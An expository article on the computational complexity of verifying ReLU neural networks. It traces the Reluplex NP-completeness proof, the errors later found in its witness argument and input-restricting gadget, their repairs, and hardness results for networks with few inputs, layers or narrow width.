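# NP-completeness of ReLU network verification: the Reluplex proof and its correction

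## ReLU network verification and the 2017 proof

Verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that it behaves acceptably on every input in some range. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented an algorithm that produces such proofs for networks made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. In an appendix, they argued that the problem their algorithm solves is NP-complete, which roughly means that there is probably no method that is fast on every instance. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired errors in both halves of that argument, so the theorem still holds.

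### Networks and queries

A ReLU network turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, sums the results and adds a constant called the bias. Most nodes then apply the ReLU function, max(0, x), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. A ReLU is called active when it passes its input on and inactive when it outputs 0. Some nodes, usually those in the last layer, output the sum without applying ReLU.

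Lecture notes by Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, contain a small example with two inputs and three ReLUs:

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so this network computes the larger of its two inputs. Bollig then keeps the shape and changes the weights:

y = 0.24 · max(0, 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84 · max(0, −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97 · max(0, 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

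The network's behavior is now much less clear. It outputs 3.049 on the input (3, 2) and 9.026 on (4, 9), which looks like a slightly noisy maximum, but two test runs don't bound how far its output can be from the maximum on other inputs.

A verification query makes that kind of worry precise. It consists of a network, a set of linear constraints on the inputs and a set of linear constraints on the outputs, and the question is whether some input that meets the first set produces an output that meets the second. (Sälzer and Lange call this reachability.) All the constraints have to hold together; the format has "and" but no "or". Suppose the safety property is that the output of Bollig's second network stays below 10.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 10. The query describes a violation of the property:

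0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 10, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 10, y ≥ 10.5

The answer is yes. The input (10, 0) gives y = 10.853, so the query is satisfiable and the property is false, with (10, 0) as the counterexample. If the limit is 11 instead of 10.5, the answer is no and the property holds. (The three outer weights are positive, so the output is largest at a corner of the square of allowed inputs, and no corner gives more than 10.853.)

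Properties of real classifiers can be expressed in the same form. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input if changing each coordinate by at most δ never changes the label the network assigns. The corresponding query constrains each input coordinate to within δ of its original value and requires a given rival label to score at least as well as the original label. Each rival label needs its own query because a query cannot contain "or".

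The ReLUs make such queries hard. Once we fix which ReLUs are active and which are inactive, every node computes a linear function, and the query becomes a linear program, a system of linear equations and inequalities that computers can solve efficiently. But a network with m ReLUs has 2ᵐ combinations to try, which is more than a trillion for 40 ReLUs. Whether a cleverer method can avoid this exponential growth is a question for complexity theory.

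### P, NP and witnesses

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or cube. Size means the number of symbols needed to write the problem down. The size of a verification query includes the digits of every weight, so the theory uses rational weights, whose numerators and denominators have finitely many digits. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve.

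NP is the class of problems whose yes answers have witnesses, which are pieces of evidence that have polynomial length in the size of the problem and that a computer can check in polynomial time. The limit on length is necessary because merely reading exponentially long evidence takes exponential time, even if the check is quick relative to the evidence's length. Witnesses are usually short in problems about true and false values, but they are not guaranteed to be short in problems about real numbers, because the decimal expansion of √2 never ends and even a fraction can have a numerator and denominator of any length.

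The standard NP problem is 3-SAT. An instance is a list of clauses, each an "or" of three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true. A witness is such an assignment, which takes one bit per variable to write down and one pass through the clauses to check.

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for B yields a fast algorithm for A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Since 3-SAT is NP-complete, reducing 3-SAT to a new problem shows that the new problem is NP-hard.

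If P ≠ NP, no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP (Basu and Sabin, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, 2026), but as of December 2026 the question is still open. On 3 December the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). A day later the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) covered announced solutions to the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, two of its prize problems, but none to P versus NP. Two other recent breakthroughs are closely related to the question but do not settle it. In October OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time, but the bound on its running time, which Fortnow gives in *The Exponential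 Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), still grows faster than every polynomial. In November Anthropic proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, and *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains why P ≠ NP does not follow from it.

Verification also involves the class co-NP, in which no answers have witnesses. "Is this network safe?" is a co-NP question because the network is safe exactly when the answer to the query is no. A single bad input is a witness that the network is unsafe, but a proof of safety must cover every allowed input.

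### The claim and its first half

The appendix of the *Reluplex* paper opens with a network N and a property φ, which is a conjunction of linear constraints on the inputs and linear constraints on the outputs. *Reluplex* claims that deciding whether φ is satisfiable on N is NP-complete, which requires showing that the problem is both in NP and NP-hard.

Katz and colleagues argue in two sentences that the problem is in NP. Their witness is an assignment of values to the input variables. To check it, one feeds the values forward through the network and tests whether the input and output constraints hold. For the query about Bollig's second network, the witness would be the pair (10, 0), and checking it would mean computing 10.853 and comparing it with 10.5.

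### The reduction from 3-SAT

To prove hardness, Katz and colleagues describe how to turn any 3-SAT formula into a network and a set of constraints, so that the resulting query is satisfiable exactly when the formula is. The network has one input for each variable of the formula, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. At first they assume that the inputs take only these two values.

They assemble the network from gadgets, small pieces of network that each imitate one logical operation. The negation gadget computes

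1 − x

and so swaps 0 and 1. It needs only a weight of −1 and a bias of 1. The disjunction gadget takes the three literals q₁, q₂ and q₃ of a clause, negated beforehand where necessary, and computes

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The gadget adds up the three literals and caps the total at 1. If all three literals are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the gadget outputs 0. If one literal is 1, the ReLU receives 0 and the gadget outputs 1. If two or three literals are 1, the ReLU receives a negative number and outputs 0, so the gadget still outputs 1. Katz and colleagues call this cap the crux of the gadget.

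The conjunction gadget is a plain sum. For a formula with n clauses it computes

y = y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ

where yᵢ is the output of the i-th disjunction gadget, and the output constraint of the query is y = n. Each yᵢ is 0 or 1, so the sum reaches n only if every clause is true.

Take the formula with the two clauses (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃). Its network computes

y₁ = 1 − max(0, 1 − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃))

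y₂ = 1 − max(0, 1 − ((1 − x₁) + x₂ + (1 − x₃)))

y = y₁ + y₂

and the query requires y = 2. Setting only x₂ to true satisfies the formula. Setting x₁ and x₃ to true and x₂ to false does not, because it makes every literal of the second clause false.

| | Input (0, 1, 0) | Input (1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Literals of the first clause | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| y₁ | 1 − max(0, 1 − 1) = 1 | 1 − max(0, 1 − 2) = 1 |
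| Literals of the second clause | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| y₂ | 1 − max(0, 1 − 3) = 1 | 1 − max(0, 1 − 0) = 0 |
| y | 2 | 1 |
| Is y = 2? | yes | no |

The right-hand column also shows why the cap is needed. The first clause has two true literals and the second has none. A network that only added up literals would get 2 + 0 = 2 and meet the output constraint, even though the second clause is not satisfied. A purely linear network cannot apply the cap.

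The translation produces a network whose size grows in proportion to the size of the formula. A formula with n clauses needs n disjunction gadgets with one ReLU each, at most 3n negation gadgets and a single conjunction gadget.

### Inputs between 0 and 1

A verification query cannot express the assumption that inputs are exactly 0 or 1. Networks take real numbers, and the query format allows only linear constraints joined by "and". If two inputs satisfy these constraints, so does every point on the straight line between them, so constraints that allow x to be either 0 or 1 also allow it to be ½. Sälzer and Lange make the same point geometrically when they restate the construction, noting that the 0/1 inputs are separate corner points, which a conjunction of inequalities cannot include without also including points between them.

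With the gadgets described so far, this would break the reduction. Suppose each input is constrained only to lie between 0 and 1, and set every input to ½. A negated variable then also has the value 1 − ½ = ½. Every clause adds up to 3/2, every disjunction gadget caps that at 1, and the final sum is n. This happens for every 3-SAT formula, so every query would have the answer yes, even when no assignment satisfies the formula.

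Katz and colleagues saw that the assumption needed replacing, and their remedy is to make the network itself police its inputs. Input constraints cannot cut the middle out of an interval, but a ReLU node computes a function that is not linear, and a constraint on the output of such a function can in principle rule out a middle stretch while leaving both ends. They fix a very small number ε > 0 and let each input range over [0, 1]. For each input x they then add an auxiliary gadget with two ReLUs, which computes

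max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

and they require the output of this gadget to lie in [0, ε]. They state that, for x in [0, 1], the requirement holds if and only if x lies in [0, ε] or in [1 − ε, 1], and they describe this as straightforward to show. Inputs are then no longer exactly 0 or 1, but each one is within ε of 0 or within ε of 1.

The rest of the construction has to tolerate that slack. Negation does no harm, since it turns a value within ε of 0 into one within ε of 1 and the other way round. A disjunction gadget whose three literals all lie in [0, ε] now outputs something in [0, 3ε] instead of exactly 0. If at least one literal lies in [1 − ε, 1], the output lies in [1 − ε, 1]. (The appendix prints that literal's interval as [1 − ε, ε], evidently a slip of the pen.) When every clause has a literal close to 1, the sum y is therefore at least n(1 − ε), and Katz and colleagues relax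 the final constraint from y = n to

n(1 − ε) ≤ y ≤ n

The relaxed range must still exclude any formula with a false clause. If all the literals in one clause are close to 0, that clause contributes at most 3ε. The other n − 1 clauses contribute at most 1 each, so y is at most n − 1 + 3ε. This is less than n(1 − ε) whenever ε is below 1/(n + 3), the condition given in the appendix.

For the formula with two clauses, ε must be below 1/5. With ε = 0.1, the final constraint becomes 1.8 ≤ y ≤ 2. The input (0, 0.9, 0), a perturbed version of the satisfying assignment, gives y₁ = 0.9 and y₂ = 1, so y = 1.9 and the constraint holds. Perturbing each coordinate of the failing assignment by the full 0.1 gives (0.9, 0.1, 0.9). Then y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0.3, so y = 1.3 and the constraint fails.

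The finished query constrains every input to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and every auxiliary output to [0, ε], and it includes the relaxed constraint on y. For a formula with k variables and n clauses, the network contains n + 2k ReLUs. Katz and colleagues conclude that the constraints are satisfiable on this network if and only if the original formula is satisfiable. They add that a satisfying input gives a satisfying assignment for the formula when every input in [0, ε] is read as 0 and every input in [1 − ε, 1] as 1.

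## The errors found in 2021 and their repair

### A witness of unknown length

In their 2017 proof of membership in NP, Katz and colleagues use a satisfying input as the witness and explain how to check it. Sälzer and Lange accept the check, because running an input through the network takes time polynomial in the combined size of the network, the constraints and the input. They object that the input might be too long. A witness's length must be polynomial in the size of the query, and Katz and colleagues do not limit how many digits a satisfying input might need.

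This may look like a formality, but for slightly richer constraints no such limit exists. Suppose that constraints could multiply unknowns together. Then x² = 2 would be a legal constraint, and its only solutions, √2 and −√2, are irrational, so nobody can write them down as fractions. Systems with rational solutions can be just as troublesome:

x₀ = 2, x₁ = x₀², x₂ = x₁², …, xₙ = xₙ₋₁²

Each constraint squares the previous number, so xₙ = 2^(2ⁿ), which has 2ⁿ + 1 binary digits. For n = 40, the constraints fit on a single page, but the solution has more than a trillion digits. A solution can be this long even when its values are small. If x₀ = ½, every value stays between 0 and 1, but the denominator of xₙ is still 2^(2ⁿ).

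Verification queries do not allow such products, since a network multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights. The theorem holds because of this restriction, so a proof must use it, and the 2017 argument does not. That argument, which only substitutes the values and checks them, would apply equally well to the squaring system, even though the values there are exponentially long.

In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, the journal version of their paper, Sälzer and Lange (2022) raise the stronger objection that, without a bound, the argument does not show that a computer could eventually confirm every yes answer. A program can try all fractions one after another, but it will find a satisfying input only if at least one consists of fractions, and that also needs proof.

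### Guessing the activation pattern

Sälzer and Lange's repair uses a different witness, the activation pattern. It records for each ReLU whether it is active or inactive, which takes one bit per ReLU, so its length is not in doubt. To check a pattern, one replaces every ReLU equation y = max(0, s), where s is the weighted sum entering the node, with linear constraints:

- s ≥ 0 and y = s, if the pattern marks the ReLU as active
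- s ≤ 0 and y = 0, if the pattern marks it as inactive

For a fixed activation pattern, the node constraints and the input and output constraints form a linear program whose unknowns are the inputs and the values of all the nodes. Its size is proportional to that of the query, so a computer can solve it in polynomial time. Any solution satisfies the query, because the constraints force every node to take the value the network computes. Conversely, every satisfying input has an activation pattern whose linear program has a solution. The query is therefore satisfiable exactly when the linear program for at least one pattern has a solution.

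A network with two ReLUs shows the procedure at work:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

This network computes the absolute value of x. Suppose the query requires −3 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 2. There are four patterns to consider.

| max(0, x) | max(0, −x) | What the pattern implies | Solvable with −3 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x = 0, y = 0 | no |
| active | inactive | x ≥ 0, y = x | no, since y is at most 1 |
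| inactive | active | x ≤ 0, y = −x | yes, for x from −3 to −2 |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0, y = 0 | no |

The witness is the pattern "inactive, active". Someone checking it solves one linear program and can ignore the other three rows. Finding the right row may take exponentially many attempts in a larger network, but membership in NP only requires that a correct guess can be checked in polynomial time.

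Sälzer and Lange conclude that the guessing in this problem belongs to the ReLUs and not to the inputs. Inputs range over infinitely many real numbers, yet linear programming finds them efficiently once the pattern is fixed. (This is also why queries with only a few ReLUs are easy, a case for the next section.)

A more familiar proof of membership in NP uses mixed-integer linear programs, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. It gives each ReLU a variable that is 0 or 1, which selects the inactive or active case, and a constant M larger than any value the node can receive. Sälzer and Lange point out that a suitable M is guaranteed to exist only if the query bounds every input, which it need not do. Guessing the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs works without these bounds.

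Their journal version also extends the argument to every activation function that consists of finitely many linear pieces. The witness now records which piece each node uses. Some of these functions jump between pieces, so the check has to distinguish s < t from s ≤ t at a jump point t, but ordinary linear programs do not allow strict inequalities. Sälzer and Lange therefore replace s < t with s ≤ t + z and check that the minimum z is negative. The argument also covers constraints containing "or", because the witness can record which alternative holds.

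### The bound that the 2017 proof needed

In their 2021 paper, Sälzer and Lange wrote that they knew of no argument limiting the length of satisfying inputs, though one might exist. The journal version derives such a limit from their own repair. Any satisfiable query has a satisfying input, possibly an irrational one, and that input has an activation pattern. The linear program for the pattern is solvable and has only rational coefficients, so by a standard theorem it has a solution whose length is polynomial in the size of the program. The input values in that solution form a short input that satisfies the query.

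In the absolute-value example, −√5 is a satisfying input, but it is irrational, so its digits can't be written out in full. The linear program for its activation pattern allows every value from −3 to −2, and both of those endpoints are short to write.

The theorem about linear programs follows from elementary algebra. If a linear program is solvable, treating some of its constraints as exact equations and setting any leftover unknowns to 0 determines a solution. Each unknown is then a quotient of two determinants. With m unknowns and whole-number coefficients of b bits, each determinant has at most about m(b + log₂ m) bits. For 1,000 unknowns and 32-bit coefficients, this is about 42,000 bits, whereas the squaring system with n = 1,000 would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ bits.

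So Katz and colleagues had chosen a valid witness, but they had not shown that one of polynomial length always exists. Every satisfiable query does have a satisfying input of that length, and one can check it by running the network, as they described.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, observes that membership in NP also follows from Sontag's theorem, from *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy* (1985). The theorem is about sentences of real addition, which are statements about real numbers that use only addition, comparison, rational constants, the connectives "and", "or" and "not", and the quantifiers "there exists" and "for all". Unknowns may be multiplied by constants but not by each other. Deciding whether such sentences are true is complete for level k of the polynomial hierarchy when they start with "there exists" and have k alternating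 blocks of quantifiers. The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes whose first level is NP.

A verification query has only one block of quantifiers. For the query to be satisfiable, there must exist inputs and node values such that every node computes its value correctly and all the constraints hold. Wurm shows that the formula describing the network grows in proportion to the network, so the query is a case of Sontag's theorem with k = 1. The theorem was 32 years old when *Reluplex* appeared, and Wurm remarks that verification researchers have been repeatedly proving its simplest case for a decade.

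The argument works only when the weights are fixed. They may instead be unknown, for instance when the question is whether a hardware fault could change them in a way that makes the network unsafe. Each node then multiplies one unknown by another, so the problem can no longer be expressed with real addition alone. Wurm proves that verification becomes as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even for networks without ReLUs. Such systems can include equations like x² = 2, and short witnesses are no longer guaranteed.

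### A gadget that excludes nothing

The hardness half of the 2017 proof breaks down at the auxiliary gadget, which should keep each input x within ε of 0 or within ε of 1. The gadget computes

g(x) = max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

and the query requires 0 ≤ g(x) ≤ ε. Sälzer and Lange give the counterexample x = 2ε. For small ε both terms are then 0, so g(x) = 0, which the requirement permits.

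They add that for any ε up to ½ the requirement holds on the whole interval. The function g falls from ε to 0 as x goes from 0 to ε, stays at 0 until x reaches 1 − ε, and then climbs back to ε at x = 1. Its value is always between 0 and ε, so the gadget excludes no point in the interval.

The counterexample x = 2ε refutes the claim about the gadget, but it does not by itself show that the reduction gives wrong answers, since 2ε is still close to 0. The input ½, which the gadget was meant to rule out, does show this. Consider the formula made of all eight clauses that one can form from x₁, x₂ and x₃ by negating some, all or none of them:

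(x₁ or x₂ or x₃), (x₁ or x₂ or not x₃), …, (not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃)

No assignment satisfies this formula, because each of the eight assignments makes exactly one clause false. Setting all three variables to false, for example, falsifies the first clause. With n = 8 clauses, the 2017 proof requires ε to be below 1/11, so let ε = 0.05. Setting every input to ½ in the printed formulas gives:

g(½) = max(0, 0.05 − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − 0.95) = 0, and the query allows 0 to 0.05

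yᵢ = 1 − max(0, 1 − (½ + ½ + ½)) = 1 for every clause, since a negated ½ is still ½

y = 8, and the query allows 7.6 to 8

Every constraint holds, so the query is satisfiable even though the formula is not. The query is also satisfiable for every other formula, so its answer does not determine whether a formula is satisfiable.

### Two ways to fix the gadget

The functions in these gadgets are convex, meaning that their graphs never bend downwards. The inputs at which a convex function stays below a limit form a single interval, so an upper limit cannot exclude the middle of [0, 1] while keeping both ends. A lower limit can do this, but the one in the 2017 requirement is 0, which excludes nothing because g is never negative.

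Katz and colleagues corrected this in the journal version of *Reluplex*, published in 2021, by raising the lower limit on the gadget's output. The output must now lie between ε/2 and ε, which happens exactly when x is within ε/2 of 0 or 1. The final constraint becomes n(1 − ε/2) ≤ y ≤ n, and ε must be below 2/(n + 3).

For the formula with eight clauses, 2/(n + 3) is about 0.18, so ε = 0.1 is small enough. Each input must now lie in [0, 0.05] or [0.95, 1]. The input ½ no longer qualifies, because g(½) = 0 is less than 0.05. Any inputs that qualify are close to a true/false assignment, and that assignment makes one clause false. The three literals of that clause are at most 0.05 each, so the clause outputs at most 0.15. The other seven clauses output at most 1 each, so y is at most 7.15. The query requires y to be at least 7.6, so it is unsatisfiable, as it should be.

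Sälzer and Lange replace the gadget altogether. Theirs computes

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

which equals the distance from x to ½, minus ½. They require the output to be exactly 0. Only two real numbers lie at distance ½ from ½, namely 0 and 1, so the inputs are true/false values with no slack. The proof then needs no ε, and the final constraint goes back to y = n. It doesn't even need the condition that inputs lie between 0 and 1, because the gadget enforces it.

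The next table compares the three requirements, with ε = 0.1 for the two that use it.

| Input x | g(x) | Meets the 2017 requirement (0 to 0.1)? | Meets the corrected *Reluplex* requirement (0.05 to 0.1)? | Output of Sälzer and Lange's gadget | Is it 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | yes | yes | 0 | yes |
| 0.03 | 0.07 | yes | yes | −0.03 | no |
| 0.2 | 0 | yes | no | −0.2 | no |
| 0.5 | 0 | yes | no | −0.5 | no |
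| 1 | 0.1 | yes | yes | 0 | yes |

Both repairs are sound. The corrected *Reluplex* version stays closer to the original but has to track the slack through the rest of the proof. Sälzer and Lange's version makes the remaining steps as simple as they were for inputs of exactly 0 and 1.

### Publication history and credit

The journal version of *Reluplex* came out while Sälzer and Lange's conference paper was still being processed. They acknowledge in footnotes that it repairs the gadget, slightly differently from theirs, but leaves the membership argument uncorrected. The journal version still offers the satisfying input as a witness without bounding its length. Between the two *Reluplex* papers, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) published a separate NP-completeness proof in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. Sälzer and Lange found that proof flawed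 too, because it treats numbers with the same sign as equivalent, such as −3 and −1, even though adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1.

Sälzer and Lange wrote that there was no reason to doubt the theorem itself, but that the published proofs did not establish it. Papers from 2026 still disagree about whom to credit. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) write that Katz and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues "claimed" the result and that Sälzer and Lange had "shown" it. Lange and Sälzer are crediting their own work here, but the distinction is accurate for the theorem as a whole.

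Alsmann and colleagues' own summary of the proof contains an error, however. Their gadget for keeping inputs at 0 or 1 has an additional ReLU around the whole expression. At x = ½ this turns −½ into 0, the value that the query accepts. Setting every input to ½ in their other gadgets again makes every clause output 1, so the summary, taken literally, has the same flaw as the 2017 proof. The theorem is unaffected because the gadget in the 2021 paper, to which they refer readers for the details, is correct.

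In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) credit *Reluplex* alone with establishing NP-completeness, through a reduction from 3-SAT. That reduction was faulty, and even a correct one would prove only NP-hardness. Wurm credits both Katz and colleagues and Sälzer and Lange, which is the fairest of the three versions. Katz and colleagues stated the theorem, chose a witness that works and published a correct reduction in 2021, while Sälzer and Lange proved membership in NP.

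## Which networks remain hard to verify

If the queries that make verification NP-hard require large or unusual networks, restricting the networks could make verification easy. Sälzer and Lange examined several restrictions in the papers where they repaired the proof, and later work has covered most of the other natural ones.

### Few ReLUs

Limiting the number of ReLUs removes the hardness. A verifier can try all 2ᵏ activation patterns of a network with k ReLUs, solving at most one linear program for each. With 10 ReLUs, it solves at most 1,024 linear programs, however many inputs and weights the network has. The total time is polynomial for any fixed k, and it stays polynomial even if k grows logarithmically with the query's size N, because 2 to the power log₂ N is N.

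Only ReLUs that can switch within the allowed inputs count towards k. If the input constraints keep a ReLU active, it acts as a linear node and its state doesn't have to be guessed. A query about a large network can therefore be easy if the input range is narrow, provided the verifier can identify which ReLUs never switch.

### One hidden layer and one output

The network in the repaired 3-SAT reduction has several layers, and it has a separate output for each variable in addition to the final sum. Sälzer and Lange show that one hidden layer and one output are enough. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, their network computes

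y = Σᵢ [max(0, ½ − xᵢ) + max(0, xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ max(0, 1 − sⱼ)

where sⱼ is the sum of the three literals in clause j. The hidden layer contains 2n + m ReLUs. The query requires every input to lie between 0 and 1 and the output to be exactly n/2.

The single equation y = n/2 can replace all the separate output constraints because n/2 is the largest value y can take. The two ReLUs for each variable again compute its distance from ½, which reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. The clause terms can only lower the total. When the inputs are 0 or 1, a true clause subtracts nothing and a false clause subtracts 1. No term can make up for a loss in another, so y equals n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

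For the earlier formula with the clauses (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃), the network has eight ReLUs and the required output is 1.5.

| Input | Sum of distances from ½ | Subtracted for clause 1 | Subtracted for clause 2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0.9, 0) | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

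Sälzer and Lange also prove hardness for networks in which each ReLU has only one input. They move the clauses into the output constraints, which require sⱼ ≥ 1 for every clause, and use ReLUs only to check that the network's inputs are 0 or 1. The theorem is correct, but the printed proof has a gap. It requires the checks |xᵢ − ½| − ½ to sum to 0 over all variables but does not bound the inputs, so an input above 1 can offset others at ½. For example, the formula with all eight clauses on x₁, x₂ and x₃, plus the clause (x₁ or x₂ or x₄), is unsatisfiable, but the input (½, ½, ½, 5/2) meets every constraint. Requiring all inputs to lie between 0 and 1 closes the gap, because no check can then be positive and offset a negative one.

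### Simple weights and other input regions

These constructions use a few specific weights and biases, such as −1, ½ and 1, which a real network might not contain. Sälzer and Lange therefore prove that for any positive rational numbers c and d, verification is still NP-hard if every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d. Their main idea is to represent true and false by numbers other than 1 and 0. The gadget

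d − c · max(0, −cx) − c · max(0, dx)

outputs 0 for exactly two inputs, 1/c and −d/c², so these can stand for true and false. With c = 0.3 and d = 5, they are about 3.33 and −55.6. Chains of nodes that repeatedly multiply by −c supply the other constants. Taking c = d = 1 shows that even networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1 are hard to verify in the worst case.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that networks with one hidden layer and one output are hard to verify on practically any input region that contains a ball. The hardness therefore doesn't depend on using a box with corners at 0 and 1, which is well suited to representing true/false values.

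Their reduction starts from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights. A cut divides the nodes into two groups, and its weight is the total weight of the edges between the groups. Deciding whether any cut has positive weight is NP-complete. The network has one input per node and computes

f(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ · (max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) + max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ))

where the sum runs over the edges and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between i and j. Setting one group to 1 and the other to 0 makes the output equal to the weight of the cut. Other inputs give combinations of cuts. With w₁₂ = 3, w₁₃ = −1 and w₂₃ = −1, for example, the input (0.5, 0.2, 0) gives 0.3 times the cut that separates node 1 from the rest, plus 0.2 times the cut that separates node 3:

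0.3 · (3 − 1) + 0.2 · (−1 − 1) = 0.2

Such a combination can be positive only if at least one cut is positive. Halving all the inputs halves the output, so a network with a positive output anywhere also has one arbitrarily close to the origin. The shape of the region therefore doesn't matter.

The same construction rules out any fast algorithm that always estimates a network's maximum output to within a constant factor, such as 10, unless P equals NP. The estimate would be positive exactly when the maximum is positive, so the algorithm would solve the cut problem.

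### Few inputs and few layers

All these reductions use one input per variable or node. An image classifier has many inputs, but a small controller may have only a few, in which case most activation patterns never occur.

With two inputs, each ReLU in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive along a straight line. A hundred lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, so 100 ReLUs can produce at most 5,051 of their roughly 10³⁰ conceivable activation patterns. With d inputs and n ReLUs in each hidden layer, the first hidden layer creates at most about nᵈ regions. That layer is linear within each region, so the second hidden layer can divide each region into at most about nᵈ pieces. Complexity theorists usually count the output layer too, so a network with ℓ layers has ℓ − 1 hidden layers and at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions.

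A verifier can list the regions layer by layer and solve a linear program in each. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) show that the number of steps this takes is n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the query size. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if the numbers of inputs and layers are both fixed. The table gives the approximate bounds for 100 ReLUs per hidden layer.

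| Inputs | Hidden layers | Bound on regions | Activation patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10⁴ | 10³⁰ |
| 2 | 3 | 10¹² | 10⁹⁰ |
| 10 | 1 | 10²⁰ | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | 3 | 10⁶⁰ | 10⁹⁰ |
| 784 | 1 | 10¹⁵⁶⁸ | 10³⁰ |

The last row corresponds to a small image of 28 by 28 pixels. Counting regions doesn't help at that size because the bound is far larger than the number of activation patterns.

Verification remains hard when only the number of layers is fixed, even with one hidden layer. Fixing only the number of inputs doesn't help either, because Froese and colleagues prove NP-hardness for networks with a single input and unlimited depth. Depth lets a few ReLUs produce many linear pieces. For example, two ReLUs can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half by computing 2 · max(0, x) − 4 · max(0, x − ½). Repeating this 40 times takes 80 ReLUs and divides the interval into more than a trillion pieces.

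For a fixed number of layers, the remaining question is whether the exponent has to grow with d. A running time such as 2ᵈ · n² would be far better than nᵈ. Froese and colleagues give strong evidence against any such algorithm, even for one hidden layer. They start from a graph in which each node has one of k colours, and ask whether it contains one node of each colour such that all k are connected to each other. Their network has only k inputs, one per colour, and the value of each input selects a node. The nodes are labelled with whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13, chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum. The sum of two inputs therefore identifies a pair of nodes, and the network can increase its output if that pair shares an edge. Its maximum output is k + k(k−1)/2 if the k nodes exist and at least 1 lower if they don't.

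This makes verification W[1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs, d. An algorithm whose exponent did not depend on d would yield similar algorithms for the graph problem and every other problem in the class W[1]. Most complexity theorists believe that no such algorithms exist.

Froese and colleagues also derived a sharper bound from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT has no subexponential algorithm. If it holds, the exponent must grow in proportion to d when the depth is fixed, and in proportion to ℓ when the number of inputs is fixed, so listing the regions is essentially optimal. They published the extended version of their paper on 3 September 2026. A month later, OpenAI's subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT refuted the hypothesis, so the claim of optimality is no longer supported. The W[1]-hardness result still stands because it doesn't rely on the hypothesis.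 The new algorithm also doesn't automatically give a faster verifier. Translating a query directly into 3-SAT requires at least one variable per ReLU, and for small d even a subexponential search over that many variables can take longer than listing the regions.

### Narrow networks

Limiting the width, the number of nodes in each hidden layer, does not make verification easy if the depth can grow. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verification is NP-complete even for networks with four inputs and at most four nodes per layer. Verification is easy if both width and depth are fixed, because the number of ReLUs is then fixed too.

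The networks built by Bournez and colleagues simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They encode the machine's memory as a number between 0 and 1, written in base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3. Leaving out 0 and 2 creates gaps between numbers that start with different digits, so a ReLU network, whose output cannot jump, can still read the first digit. But the input region also contains numbers with the digits 0 and 2, which do not represent any memory contents. This is a new form of the problem that made the 2017 gadget fail. To handle it, Bournez and colleagues use one of the four values as an alarm, which starts at 0, rises when the simulated machine reads an invalid digit, and never falls.

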